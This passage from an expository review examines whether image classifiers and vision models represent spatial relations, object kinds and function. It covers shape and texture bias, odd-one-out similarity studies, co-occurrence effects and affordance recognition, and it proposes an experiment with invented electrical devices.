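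Researchers have also given some of the same tests to newer systems. In *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests*, Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2025) report giving 51 tests to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro between August and November 2024. These models answer questions about pictures in ordinary language instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, as image classifiers do. Twenty-two of the tests, including a small set of relational and coordinate changes, came from MindSet: Vision.

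The models named plainly drawn objects as well as people did, or better. But each model scored more than two standard deviations below the human average on 16 to 18 of the 50 tests that allowed this comparison, which in a patient would count as a clinically significant impairment. They had particular trouble comparing simple elements, such as the lengths of lines, and recognising overlapping shapes. Tangtartharakul and Storrs also cite research in which such models could not trace the path of a line, as a model would have to do to follow a wire.

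In other research they cite, on openly available models, the part that processes the picture contained enough readable information about properties such as relative length, but the part that writes the answer used it poorly. All these models are from 2024 or earlier, so the scores may not apply to current ones.

### Teaching networks a relation

In *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023) trained AlexNet (2012) and ResNet-50 (2015) directly on relations and then changed the shapes. In one task, the networks judged whether two shapes were the same. In another, they judged whether a closed figure enclosed a dot, in pictures that also contained stray fragments of contour. In a third, they judged which polygons had more sides. As in the earlier experiment with circles and squares, the researchers retrained either the last layer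 only or the whole network. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Relation | Result with the kind of shapes used in training | Result with new shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Same or different | 82.2% (last layer retrained) | Near chance |
| Dot inside a closed figure | Chance (last layer), 74% (whole network) | About 66% |
| More or fewer sides | Learned with 3 to 5 sides (whole network) | Chance with 6 to 10 sides |

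People learned all three relations from relatively few examples and applied them to new shapes without difficulty.

The enclosure task is the most relevant one for electrical circuits because the network has to distinguish a closed contour from loose pieces. Follow-up tests by Baker and colleagues indicated that the networks' answers did not depend on enclosure, so their 66% accuracy on new shapes must have come from some other cue that often gave the right answer. A classifier for closed electrical circuits could similarly rely on the number of loose wire ends in view, which tends to be lower in photographs of closed circuits.

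*Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) argues that CNNs can learn this relation through meta-learning, in which a network trains on many related tasks so that it learns new ones faster. If so, CNNs' difficulty with such relations may have more to do with how researchers usually train them than with convolution.

Another possibility is that ordinary networks do badly because they never separate a picture into objects. Object-centric networks try to give each object its own set of activations. In Slot Attention, a method from 2020, the network has several sets, called slots, that compete for each position in the picture. Leaving out some details, the share of position *p* that goes to slot *s* is

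share(*p*, *s*) = exp(*k*ₚ · *q*ₛ) / Σₜ exp(*k*ₚ · *q*ₜ)

where *k*ₚ describes what is at the position and *q*ₛ depends on what the slot already contains. If there are two slots and the products are 2 and 0, the first slot gets 88% of the position and the second gets 12%. The network updates each slot from its share of the picture and repeats the calculation, and the slots gradually settle on different objects.

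Puebla and Bowers (2024), in *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks*, compared a ResNet-50 with six models that other researchers had proposed for this kind of reasoning. Two used Slot Attention and two moved their attention around the picture step by step. The other two were vision transformers, one of them a CLIP model from 2021. The rest date from 2020 to 2023. All of them learned four tasks:

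| Task | Shapes in the picture | What the model has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Match to sample | 3 | Which of two shapes matches the one at the top |
| Same or different | 2 | Whether the two shapes are the same |
| Second-order same or different | 4, in two pairs | Whether both pairs show the same relation |
| Relational match to sample | 6, in three pairs | Which of two pairs shows the same relation as the pair at the top |

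In the last task, a pair of identical stars at the top matches a pair of identical squares, even though stars and squares look nothing alike. To solve it, a model has to compare the relations within the pairs, rather than appearances across them. A person would have to do much the same to see that two electrical circuits built from different components are both closed.

For each task, Puebla and Bowers trained the models on 28,000 pictures of one family of outlines, then tested them on new pictures from that family and on 13 other sets, including filled shapes, open contours and polygons with thicker lines. The object-centric models separated the objects well, even in many of the unfamiliar sets. On the simpler tasks, this helped them learn the relations and apply them to new shapes better than the ResNet-50 did, but they still struggled with the harder tasks and sets. Puebla and Bowers concluded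 that abstract visual reasoning remained an open challenge.

They also question a 2023 study's finding that a CLIP model could judge sameness in seven sets of unfamiliar shapes, because the study left out four sets that were among the hardest in previous work.

One of the Slot Attention models, from 2023, compares two objects by multiplying their descriptions together. It passes on the result and the objects' positions, but not the descriptions themselves, so later layers learn mostly from how alike the objects are. This is enough for judging whether two objects are the same, but it may not be enough for electrical circuits, because a cell can be connected to a bulb without resembling it.

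### Matching a new object by shape or texture

When two-year-olds are shown an invented object called a "dax" and asked which of two other objects is also a dax, they usually choose the one with the same shape over one with the same colour or texture. Ritter, Barrett and colleagues gave CNNs a test of this type in 2017 and found that the networks tended to group new objects by shape rather than colour. They did not test texture, so this result does not contradict the texture bias that Geirhos and colleagues reported a year later.

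Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, did test texture. They showed a network three pictures: an anchor, an object with the same shape as the anchor and an object with the same texture. They then used cosine similarity to compare the network's activations just before the output. If the anchor's activations were more similar to those for the shape match than to those for the texture match, they counted a shape choice, and otherwise a texture choice. Every trial therefore counts, whereas the cue-conflict test had to discard answers that matched neither cue.

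The team first used the old cue-conflict pictures, on which a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet chose shape only 2% of the time, even less often than in the original test. When the team replaced the textured background with white, every network preferred shape, though the first ResNet-50 did so only slightly. The ViT-B/16 chose shape 70% to 80% of the time, as did a CLIP model and a network trained on video from a young child's head-mounted camera. A ResNet-50 trained without labels, using a 2021 method called DINO, chose shape nearly 100% of the time.

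But an untrained ResNet-50 with random weights also had a fairly strong preference for shape. The anchor and its shape match occupied exactly the same pixels in these pictures, so a network could pair them without having learned anything about shape.

The final experiment avoided both familiar objects and this overlap. The team filled 16 simple invented shapes with 16 textures to make 256 objects. Each object could serve as the anchor with 15 shape matches and 15 texture matches, for 256 × 15 × 15 = 57,600 trials. In one version, the objects appeared at random positions, and the untrained ResNet-50 now chose the shape match close to 50% of the time. Trained networks preferred shape more than their untrained counterparts did, so something they had learned about shape carried over to new objects. This preference was weaker than with the familiar objects. For most networks, it also shrank as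 the objects got larger, and some networks preferred texture at the largest sizes.

Tartaglini and colleagues provide some evidence that networks trained on photographs can generalise by shape to objects they have never seen. Grouping batteries by shape would often be wrong, since it would include a lipstick and leave out a coin cell. Children also begin with shape, but people can later learn that a coin cell and a car battery are both batteries.

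### Objections to the line figures

Most invented objects in these experiments are white or black lines on a plain background, so the objection to silhouettes also applies to them. A network might represent how the parts of a real lamp are related and still respond almost at random to a few lines.

Networks do not generally fail on plain figures, although they seem to fail on relations between the figures' parts. On the edges and hidden squares, which were also plain figures, they behaved much as people do. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, from 2016, had already found that CNN activations reflected the shapes people perceive, even in shape sets that the networks had not trained on. The networks also showed the human preference for changes such as straight to curved.

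Another reply to the objection that the figures are unfamiliar is to train networks on thousands of outlines first. The networks in Baker, Garrigan and colleagues' experiments still failed on new kinds of shapes after training. But those shapes were again unlike the training pictures, so the reply has limits. The comparison with people also isn't entirely fair, because people have years of experience sorting, matching and building things.

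A different objection is that similarity in one layer does not measure the network's behaviour. Hummel and Stankiewicz counted the mistakes people made after learning the figures. In the similarity test, the network does not learn the figures or give an answer, and every unit in the layer counts equally. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units, all with an activation of 1, and one drops to 0 when two bars stop touching. The similarity between the two pictures is still 0.9995, yet later layers could base the network's answer entirely on that unit.

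This objection is serious for the similarity results, but it applies much less to the experiments on sameness and enclosure, which measured answers and also found poor generalisation. To help settle the matter, an experimenter could train a decoder on some invented figures to judge from a frozen network's activations whether two parts touch, and then test it on other figures. If the decoder succeeded, the network would contain the information even though its overall similarities didn't reflect it.

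The networks' training may matter more than either objection. If people are sensitive to relations because they work out what physical object they are looking at, a network trained to do something similar should become more sensitive too. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* describes models that learn from sequences of views and information about how the camera moved. Without further training, these models performed as well as 350 people on an odd-one-out test of three-dimensional shape, on which standard vision models do considerably worse. Testing the multi-view models on the relational and coordinate foils would be a good test of Malhotra and colleagues' explanation.

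### An experiment with invented devices

None of these figures has a function. An experimenter could test whether a classifier represents function by building new devices from parts with recognisable uses. One might be a wooden frame holding a coin cell, a slide switch and a buzzer wired in a loop. Another could be a wire hoop with an AA cell, a toggle switch and a bulb. Each device would have a lookalike with one working part missing, such as the same wooden frame with a coat button in place of the coin cell.

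The simplest version would copy Tartaglini and colleagues' procedure, with the wooden device as the anchor and its lookalike and the working hoop as the two choices. This needs no training, so it would work with existing classifiers. They would probably match the anchor to the lookalike, which shares nearly all of its pixels. That would show only that appearance affects overall similarity more than function does, not that the classifier has no information about function.

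Training a classifier to label devices "complete" or "incomplete" would be more informative. Three kinds of source, three of switch and three of load (the part that uses the current) make 27 combinations. Training could use six of the eight combinations made from two kinds of each part. The other two would test whether the classifier can handle new combinations of parts seen in training. The remaining 19 each contain at least one kind of part absent from this training. The substitutes should also vary, or the classifier could learn to associate coat buttons with "incomplete". The frames should be different in every test.

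As with the anagrams, a pair would count only if the classifier labelled both the device and its lookalike correctly. A classifier that used only the frame would therefore score zero.

| What the classifier gets right | What it has probably learned |
|---|---|
| Only the combinations used in training | The appearance of particular sets of parts |
| New combinations of the same kinds of parts | To recognise each part and check that all three are present |
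| Devices with a new kind of source, switch or load | Something that unites the kinds, unless the new part resembles an old one |
| All of these, and it rejects a device with one wire lifted off its terminal | To use the connections as well as the parts |

A classifier could reach the second row with only a list of appearances for each part. Reaching the third row would be the first real evidence that it represents a functional category, and it would have to reach the fourth before anyone could say that it represents an electrical circuit. In the fourth test, the experimenter should also slide a wire along its terminal by the same distance, which shouldn't change the classifier's answer.

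*Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* used part of this design with other objects. It assessed four CNNs, layer by layer, on two sets of images in which shape and category varied independently. The device experiment would vary appearance independently of whether the device could work.

In the third row, a classifier might fail on new kinds of parts only because it never had the relevant information, and better pictures would not solve that problem. People accept a coin cell as a battery because they have used one or heard about it, not because of how it looks. An engineer who had never come across one might reject it too.

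The training pictures could show what unfamiliar objects do in a circuit. Some might show a grey block wired to a glowing bulb, and others a green block wired to an unlit bulb. The test would then put each block into a new device with a buzzer. Neither block looks like a battery, and a photograph can't show whether a buzzer is sounding, so a classifier that accepted only the grey block as a power source would have to be using what the block did in the training pictures. To check that the classifier hadn't merely linked the colour grey with the label "complete", the experimenter could also show it devices in which the grey block replaces the switch.

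## Grouping objects by kind or by appearance

Nobody appears to have run the experiment with invented devices, but there is plenty of evidence about how people and networks group familiar objects. Most of it comes from the odd-one-out task, which psychologists have used for decades. A person sees pictures of three objects and picks the one least like the other two. Given an AA battery, a lipstick and a car battery, someone who groups by kind will pick the lipstick, and someone who groups by appearance will probably pick the car battery. Both answers are acceptable because the task doesn't specify which sort of similarity counts.

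### How a network picks the odd one out

An experimenter can run this test on a classifier without training it further. They record one layer's activations for each picture, then calculate the dot product for each pair of pictures by multiplying each unit's two activations and adding the results. The dot product is large when the same units are strongly active for both pictures. The pair with the largest dot product counts as the most similar, and the third picture is the network's odd one out.

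The table shows how this might work in a layer with three units. The numbers and the units' meanings are invented, and few units in a real layer have such clear meanings.

| Picture | Unit 1 (small shiny cylinder) | Unit 2 (heavy box) | Unit 3 (metal terminals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA battery | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Lipstick | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Car battery | 0 | 3 | 4 |

The dot product is 3 × 3 = 9 for the AA battery and the lipstick, 1 × 4 = 4 for the two batteries, and 0 for the lipstick and the car battery. The network's odd one out is therefore the car battery. The network has a unit for something the two batteries share, but that unit contributes too little to change the answer. As with the relational foils, a layer can contain information that its overall similarities don't reflect.

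The dot product also depends on how strong the activations are. If the car battery photograph activated every unit three times as strongly, the dot product for the two batteries would be 12, and the network would reject the lipstick. The network would then seem to group the objects by kind, even though the pattern of its activations had not changed. Cosine similarity corrects for overall strength and would pair the AA battery with the lipstick in both cases (0.95 against 0.25). Researchers have used both measures.

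### Reducing millions of choices to a few dimensions

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used the task to compare people with VGG-16. The human data were 4.7 million judgements of pictures of 1,854 objects from THINGS, which covers a wide range of objects with everyday names. For the network, they used 13 photographs of each object, 24,102 in all. They used the activations of the layer just before the output to calculate the network's choices for 20 million randomly selected triplets.

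They then looked for a small number of dimensions that could explain each set of choices. Every object gets a score of zero or more on every dimension. If *S*ₐ_b is the dot product of the scores of objects *a* and *b*, the predicted probability that *a* and *b* form the most similar pair, with *c* as the odd one out, is

*p*(*a*, *b*) = exp(*S*ₐ_b) / (exp(*S*ₐ_b) + exp(*S*ₐ_c) + exp(*S*_bc))

Suppose the dot product of the AA battery and the lipstick is 2, that of the two batteries is 1, and that of the lipstick and the car battery is 0. The formula then predicts that people will reject the car battery 67% of the time, the lipstick 24% and the AA battery 9%.

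A program adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices as well as possible. It starts with 150 dimensions, keeps most scores at or near zero, and drops any dimension on which very few objects score well above zero. Because no score can be negative, one dimension can't cancel out another, which makes each more likely to stand for a separate property. The procedure left 68 dimensions for people and 70 for VGG-16. Each set captured more than 80% of the variation in similarity between images.

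### Dimensions for meaning and dimensions for looks

The program produces scores without names, so people had to work out what each dimension stood for. For VGG-16, 12 participants looked at images with high and progressively lower scores on a dimension and suggested up to five labels for it. Some dimensions seemed to be about kinds of things, such as food, home and technology, and others about looks, such as round, green, stringy, boxy or tube-shaped. The tube dimension would tend to group an AA battery with a lipstick, and the boxy one would separate a car battery from both.

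Two experts then rated every dimension as mainly semantic, mainly visual, mixed or unclear. Most of the human dimensions were semantic and a few were mixed, while a much larger share of VGG-16's were visual or mixed. Mahner and colleagues call this a visual bias. They show the shares in a chart but give figures only for the unclear dimensions, which were five of the human dimensions (7.35%) and six of the network's (8.57%).

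These ratings are a matter of judgement. The two experts gave the same answer for 82% of the dimensions, and a third settled the rest. All three belonged to the laboratory, but they did not know whether a dimension came from people or a network. A separate check that replaced the raters with a language model's representations of text also found a visual bias.

VGG-16 is an old network, and newer ones might group objects differently, so the team repeated the analysis on four others. All four had a larger share of visual or mixed dimensions than people did. The bias was smaller in CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures. CLIP dates from 2021, so the result may not hold for the best current models.

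The comparison was also slightly uneven, because people judged one picture of each object while VGG-16's dimensions had to account for 13. Photographs of the same object differ in colour, background and viewpoint, which could have added visual dimensions to the network's set. Giving the network only the pictures people saw would show how much this matters.

### Labels that fit only the best examples

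Mahner and colleagues tested the labels of VGG-16's dimensions in three ways. They made heat maps showing which parts of an image contributed most to its score on a dimension. They used an image generator to produce images with the highest possible scores. They changed the colour, shape or background of images and measured how the scores changed. The results largely supported the labels.

A direct comparison with the human dimensions was less favourable. Across all pairs of objects, the similarities derived from people correlated at 0.55 with those derived from VGG-16. The best-matched dimensions reached 0.80, but even these could cover different things. Animals consistently scored high on the human animal dimension, but on the network's version some animals scored very low, while cages, mesh and various natural objects scored high. The network's string dimension also included thin, curvy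 things that were not string.

The earlier tests could easily have missed this mismatch because they focused on what produces a high score. A picture generated to maximise the animal dimension may well show an animal, but it can't show which animals the dimension leaves out. Florian Mahner says in the Max Planck Society's *Does AI perceive and make sense of the world the same way* that standard techniques would not have found the mismatch.

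The same caution applies to the technology dimension. Its label means only that people saw mostly technology among the high-scoring pictures, not that all devices score highly or that the network groups them because of what they do.

Mahner and colleagues also removed one dimension at a time and recalculated the probabilities to find which dimension mattered most for each of 10 million triplets. It was usually a semantic dimension for people, while visual and mixed dimensions mattered more for VGG-16. People and the network often made the same choice because of different dimensions. For example, a network might pick the lipstick as the odd one out because the two batteries have dark casings.

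### Evidence that networks group by kind

ImageNet training does not directly reward a classifier for grouping classes by kind. The loss depends only on the probability that the network gives the labelled class, so for a photograph of a switch, the wrong answer "modem" counts as no better than "goldfish". Any grouping has to come from features that are useful for recognising more than one class.

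Image classifiers do group objects to some extent. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) made an odd-one-out task from CIFAR-100, an image collection that sorts 100 classes into 20 broader groups. One group, household electrical devices, includes lamps, telephones and televisions. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to do much better on this task. But members of a broad group often look alike, so the networks could be grouping them by appearance alone. Classification mistakes are hard to interpret for the same reason. A network that mistakes one breed of dog for another has chosen the right kind of animal, but also one that looks similar.

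Comparisons with human judgements test the grouping more directly. In 2018, Peterson and colleagues compared five networks with people's ratings of the similarity between pairs of images, drawn from six sets of 120. Muttenthaler and colleagues used many more networks and 1.46 million odd-one-out choices. They found almost no relation between a network's accuracy on ImageNet and its agreement with people (a correlation of 0.099), even though better classifiers were better at finding CIFAR-100's broad groups.

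*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) provides some of the best evidence for grouping by meaning. It examines which dimensions different networks share. One group of networks was nine ResNet-50s trained on different tasks, such as naming objects, detecting how far an image had been rotated and solving jigsaw puzzles. Chen and Bonner split each layer's activations into uncorrelated directions and measured how well a weighted sum of another network's activations could predict each direction. They defined a direction's universality as the median of this measure over all the other networks.

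Most directions appeared in only one network, but a few appeared in nearly all of them. Chen and Bonner took the 100 most widely shared directions from the layer just before the output. Along these directions, photographs clustered into people, animals, food and sports. They checked this by comparing the similarities between 73,000 photographs with the similarities between their captions, as measured by a language model.

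| Directions compared with the captions | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 100 most universal, trained networks | 0.37 |
| 100 least universal, trained networks | 0.00 |
| 100 most universal, untrained networks | 0.05 |

Training must therefore have produced the match with the captions. This also gives some support to the natural abstraction hypothesis because the networks had different tasks, though they had learned from similar photographs. Chen and Bonner also found that the more universal directions tended to better match the brain activity of eight people who viewed the same images.

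A correlation of 0.37 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Photographs with similar captions also tend to look similar. Two pictures of tennis matches will both contain a court, a net and people in white, so a network could place them together without any information about what tennis is. Mahner and colleagues found a similar problem in VGG-16, whose animal dimension looked semantic until they compared it with the human one. Chen and Bonner also kept only the strongest activation of each filter, wherever it occurred in the picture, so their analysis can't show whether networks share a way of representing the arrangement of parts.

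### What brings networks closer to people

Even a perfect model of the average person would not match every human judgement, because people sometimes disagree. Most people would pick a candelabra as the odd one out from a set with a cat and a dog, but their answers vary for a knife, a table and a candelabra. Earlier researchers used 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets to estimate that no model could match more than about 67% of individual choices, compared with 33% for guessing.

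Muttenthaler and colleagues found in 2022 that making a network larger or changing its architecture had essentially no effect on its agreement with people. The training data and objective mattered much more. ResNet-50s trained with different loss functions got substantially different scores, while different architectures trained the same way got similar scores even when their ImageNet accuracy was quite different. Networks trained on captioned pictures, or on labelled collections larger and more varied than ImageNet, generally agreed more with people.

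The team also tested whether the networks contained information that the raw similarities did not reflect. They multiplied each activation vector *x* by a matrix *W* before comparing the images, so that the similarity became

*S*ᵢⱼ = (*Wxᵢ*) · (*Wxⱼ*)

and chose *W* to fit the human choices. In the invented example, doubling unit 3 would raise the dot product for the two batteries from 4 to 16. The network would then reject the lipstick, without having gained any new information about batteries.

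When Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted *W* on some objects and tested it on others, agreement with human choices rose substantially. The models trained on captions or on the largest labelled collection reached 60% to 61.5%. A model built directly from the human choices, which works only for the images it was fitted on, reached about 64%. The same *W* also improved agreement on two other sets of images, where people had indicated similarity by arranging pictures on a screen. The networks therefore contain a good deal of information about human groupings that *W* can extract, but this information has less weight in the networks than in people's judgments.

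Agreement with human judgments also depended on the concept. The networks represented food and animals well but did worse on objects associated with sport or royalty, especially if they were trained only on ImageNet. ImageNet models made many mistakes even on sport triplets where the human data suggested that people would strongly agree. A racket, a ball and a pair of skates look different but are connected by what people do with them, so sport is one of the closest available comparisons for batteries and switches.

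Function may not be why the networks matched sport and royalty poorly. Both are among the less important dimensions of human choices, and the networks matched less important dimensions worse in general. A fairer comparison would use a category based on appearance that matters just as little to people.

Sport was one of the clearest clusters in Chen and Bonner's results, however, and the difference may be due to the photographs. Theirs showed everyday scenes, where a racket usually appears with a player and a court. THINGS pictures focus on one object, and a racket on its own looks little like a ball.

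### Training networks on human judgements

If networks already contain much of the information, further training might make them use it. *W* can do some of this, but *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) reports that increasing agreement with people tended to make the representations less useful for other tasks. The researchers reduced this problem by adding a term to the training objective that preserved the network's original similarities between close neighbours.

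In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) went on to retrain the networks themselves. They first fitted a large vision model, the "teacher", to the human choices, including how uncertain people seemed to be. It matched 61.7% of the choices in the test data. The team used the teacher to sort ImageNet's photographs into 500 clusters, then drew ten million triplets, typically with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, the teacher estimated how likely people were to choose each picture as the odd one out, and the team trained several other networks to reproduce these estimates.

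To test the result, the researchers collected new human judgements of three types of triplet. The table shows how often the networks matched the answer that most people gave.

| Type of triplet | Before retraining | After retraining | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different categories | 36.1% to 57.4% | 65.7% to 68.6% | 61.9% |
| Three pictures from one category | 46.0% to 62.9% | 58.9% to 62.9% | 65.9% |
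| Two pictures from one class, one from another | 82.0% to 93.7% (classifiers and caption-trained models) | Up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

A ViT-B trained as an ordinary image classifier has the lowest score in the first row, 36.1%, which is hardly better than guessing. Yet classifiers were close to the human level, or above it, when two of the pictures came from the same class. ImageNet training evidently taught them that two photographs of lizards belong together, but the similarities between the classifiers' activations contained very little information about whether a lizard belongs with a dog or a leaf. In the original ViT-B, lizards were close to some plants and fruits, which had similar textures, colours or backgrounds, but after retraining they were close to other animals.

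In an article about the research, Google DeepMind (2025) gives the similar example of a system that can identify hundreds of makes and models of car but may still fail to represent what a car has in common with an aeroplane. A classifier may likewise fail to represent what an AA battery has in common with a car battery, and it may also be misled because the AA battery looks like a different kind of object.

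Retraining also improved accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons where the networks had to learn new classes from one example each. It raised accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks often misclassify.

The retrained networks agree better with people, but this does not mean that they represent function. A network could reproduce people's choices by memorising how each kind of object looks, and still group an unfamiliar type of battery with lipsticks. Tests on new objects make simple memorisation less likely, but Muttenthaler and colleagues did not set out to test whether the networks extend a functional category to members that look unfamiliar. They also note that their models do not take context or higher-order relations into account.

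### Things that people photograph together

A network with no information about what devices do could still develop a technology dimension, because devices often appear together in photographs. Pictures labelled "mouse" often include a keyboard, a screen or a desk, and so do pictures labelled "computer keyboard". A screen in the background is good evidence for both classes and poor evidence for nearly all the others, so training will tend to strengthen the connection between features of screens and the scores for both.

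Appearing against the same background can also make two objects more alike inside the network. A class gets a high score when the activations line up with the weights for that class. A mouse and the desk around it both help to identify the class "mouse", so training pushes the activations for both towards the same weights. The same happens with keyboards and desks. A mouse and a keyboard may then have similar activations even when each appears alone on a white background, because each has become associated with desks.

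Bracci, Mraz and colleagues (2023), in *The representational hierarchy in human and artificial visual systems*, found such an effect with animals and landscapes. They used pictures of six animals and their usual surroundings, such as polar bears and ice, gorillas and jungle, or clownfish and anemones. The animals appeared against neutral backgrounds, so a picture of a polar bear contained no ice. The team also paired animals with similar body shapes, such as the gorilla and the polar bear, which live in very different places.

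Bracci and colleagues recorded the activations of AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet, and measured how similar the activations were for every pair of pictures. The polar bear should be closer to the gorilla than to the ice if the networks separated animals from landscapes, but close to the ice if they represented which things occur together. In late layers, the similarities closely followed people's judgements of which animals and scenes occur together. They report that this match depended on how often the animals and scenes appeared together in the training images, as the co-occurrence explanation predicts.

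A classifier can easily learn such associations because each training picture has a single label, which doesn't mark the pixels that belong to the object. In people, by contrast, visual cortex areas represented animals and scenes separately, and the association appeared only in frontal and parietal areas.

Something similar happens with manufactured objects. According to Muttenthaler and colleagues' 2022 study, Aminoff and colleagues found that 11 networks represented objects that go together, such as bicycles and helmets, more similarly than unrelated ones. Co-occurrence might also explain why VGG-16's animal dimension included cages and mesh, since people often photograph captive animals through bars or netting. Mahner and colleagues did not test this explanation, and mesh could also resemble fur or scales to the network.

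No published study appears to have tested whether a technology dimension arises this way. The explanation is plausible, but devices also share visible features such as buttons, screens and dark plastic, which could produce the dimension even if every device appeared alone in its photo.

Co-occurrence carries some information about function, because people keep things together that they use together. But objects that are used together, such as a bicycle and a helmet, can do different jobs. Two objects that do the same job may rarely appear in one picture, since one is usually enough. A network could still group them if they have the same surroundings. Toggle and rocker switches are both common on walls beside doors, so co-occurrence could help a network to group them correctly. Co-occurrence would probably separate an AA cell from a car battery, because an AA cell tends to appear near torches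 and toys, and a car battery near engines and spanners. A network could therefore have a strong technology dimension, with high scores for both batteries, and still not represent them as the same kind of device.

To test whether co-occurrence explains the technology dimension, an experimenter would have to change the training pictures. Removing the background from the test pictures would not be enough, because Bracci and colleagues' networks associated polar bears with ice even when no ice was visible. The experimenter could train one classifier on ordinary photographs and another on the same objects pasted onto random backgrounds, with any neighbouring objects removed. If the technology dimension were much weaker in the second classifier, co-occurrence would be a large part of the explanation. If it were not, the experimenter could test whether the dimension depended on how the devices look,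 using a radio in a wooden case and a plastic toy telephone with no electronics inside. The toy should score higher if the dimension is based on looks.

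## Recognising what an object is for

A plastic toy telephone can look like a working one but cannot make calls. A program that recognises what objects are for would have to tell the two apart, or at least contain information about telephones beyond their looks. Researchers in computer vision and robotics have worked on this problem for decades, mostly with furniture, kitchenware and hand tools.

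### Affordance and function

An affordance is an action that an object allows someone to perform. The psychologist James Gibson introduced the term in the 1960s. *Visual Affordance and Function Understanding* (Hassanin, Khan and Tahtali, 2018), a survey of later research, distinguishes affordances, which depend on the person or robot acting, from an object's function, which stays the same whoever uses it. A wall switch affords pressing to an adult but not to a toddler who can't reach it. Its function, the job its makers intended, is to open and close an electrical circuit.

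Recognising what an object affords is different from recognising what it is for. Switches, staplers and soap pumps all afford pressing, so a program that detected only this affordance would confuse them. A disconnected switch still affords pressing and is still for controlling a circuit, but it no longer controls anything. Hassanin and colleagues give the similar example of a broken or occupied chair, which people still recognise as a chair although they can't sit on it. Their survey also mentions that a suitable stone can knock in a nail, though nobody made the stone for that.

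Objects with similar shapes can have different uses. *Visual Affordance Prediction* (2025) compares a trowel, whose surface scoops, with a kitchen turner, whose surface supports food. A single object can also have several uses. According to *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025), a metal basin may be used for bathing in one place and for storing food in another.

### A chair defined by geometry

Early programs relied on definitions of function that researchers wrote by hand. *Achieving Generalized Object Recognition through Reasoning about Association of Function to Structure* (Stark and Bowyer, 1991) describes a program that recognised chairs without storing a model of any chair. Its input was a three-dimensional computer model built from flat faces, with real measurements. The program could test five things: the dimensions of a surface, the angle between two surfaces, how close together they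 were, whether there was free space around them, and whether the object would stand up.

To decide whether a person could sit on an object, the program went through these steps:

1. Find every surface, or group of level surfaces, that is big enough for a person to sit on but smaller than a couch or table top.
2. Turn the object so that the surface is parallel to the ground.
3. Check that the surface is at a suitable height.
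4. Check that there is room above it for a torso and in front of it for legs.
5. Check that the object is stable, both by itself and with a weight on different parts of the seat.

For the last step, the program found the points where the object touched the ground and drew the smallest convex outline around them. The object was stable if its centre of mass lay above the area inside. A sitter shifts the centre of mass. If the object has mass *m* and its centre is at horizontal position *c*, and a sitter of mass *w* is at position *s*, the combined centre is at

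(*mc* + *ws*) / (*m* + *w*)

Suppose a 5 kg stool has legs that reach 20 cm to either side of its centre. If a 70 kg person sits 25 cm to one side, the combined centre of mass is 70 × 25 / 75 = 23.3 cm from the middle, which is beyond the legs, so the stool tips over.

In Stark and Bowyer's worked example, an armchair had three surfaces of the right size: the seat, the back and the underside of the seat. The back failed the height test because nothing would hold it up at the right height once it was level. The underside failed the stability test. The program then looked for an upright surface beside the seat and a level one on each side, and classified the object as an armchair.

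The team tested 101 objects, which their designers had sorted into chairs and other things by intuition. The program recognised 37 of the 38 chairs, missing one that had no continuous surface of the right size. But it also classified 17 of the 63 other objects as chairs, including a rubbish bin that a person could turn over and sit on. *Indexing Function-Based Categories for Generic Recognition* (Stark and Bowyer, 1992) extended the program to other furniture and more than 250 objects, and it had the same weakness. When its labels differed from people's, the object could usually serve as furniture if someone turned it to an unusual position.

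The program was right that a person could sit on the bin but wrong about its function, since the bin's makers intended it for rubbish. The allowed sizes and heights came from research on human bodies, so the program recognised an affordance for a typical person, although its designers called the method function-based.

Geometry also leaves out what an object is made of, so a cardboard chair of the right size would pass all five steps. *Recognizing Object Function Through Reasoning About 3-D Shape and Dynamic Physical Properties* (Stark, 1994) describes a later program that used shape only to suggest a function, then confirmed or rejected it by applying test forces to parts of the object. *Function from visual analysis and physical interaction* (Sutton, Stark and Bowyer, 1998) describes a successor that planned physical interactions with furniture and dishes.

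Stark and Bowyer limited their approach to objects whose purpose shows in their external structure, which excludes batteries. The approach could partly cover switches, because one could write a test for a lever that a finger can move, but not for the contacts inside.

### A network trained to predict actions

In *Learning Intermediate Features of Object Affordances with a Convolutional Neural Network*, Wang and Tarr (2020) used a network to find the visual signs of an affordance. They gave people the names of ImageNet categories and asked, "What can you do with that object?" They then labelled every picture in each category with the top five answers. This produced 334 actions for about 500 categories, and they kept 55 that each applied to at least eight categories.

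An object can allow many actions, so the network, a ResNet-18, estimated a separate probability *p*ₐ for each action *a*. The label *y*ₐ is 1 if people listed the action for that category and 0 if they did not, and the loss is

loss = −Σₐ [*y*ₐ log *p*ₐ + (1 − *y*ₐ) log(1 − *p*ₐ)]

The team trained the network on about 630,000 pictures and tested it on about 71,000. No category appeared in both sets, so the network could not succeed on the test pictures by recognising a familiar category and recalling its actions. Some actions, such as "hold", apply to far more objects than others, such as "thrust", so the team repeated the training with extra copies of pictures with rare labels. Accuracy is the average percentage of affordance labels that the network predicted correctly.

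| Method | Accuracy, training categories | Accuracy, new categories |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the most frequent actions | 7.6% | 6.9% |
| Training from scratch | 71.4% | 37.5% |
| Retraining a network that had learned to name objects | 80.4% | 44.6% |
| From scratch, with extra copies | 85.1% | 53.4% |
| Retraining, with extra copies | 87.6% | 55.4% |

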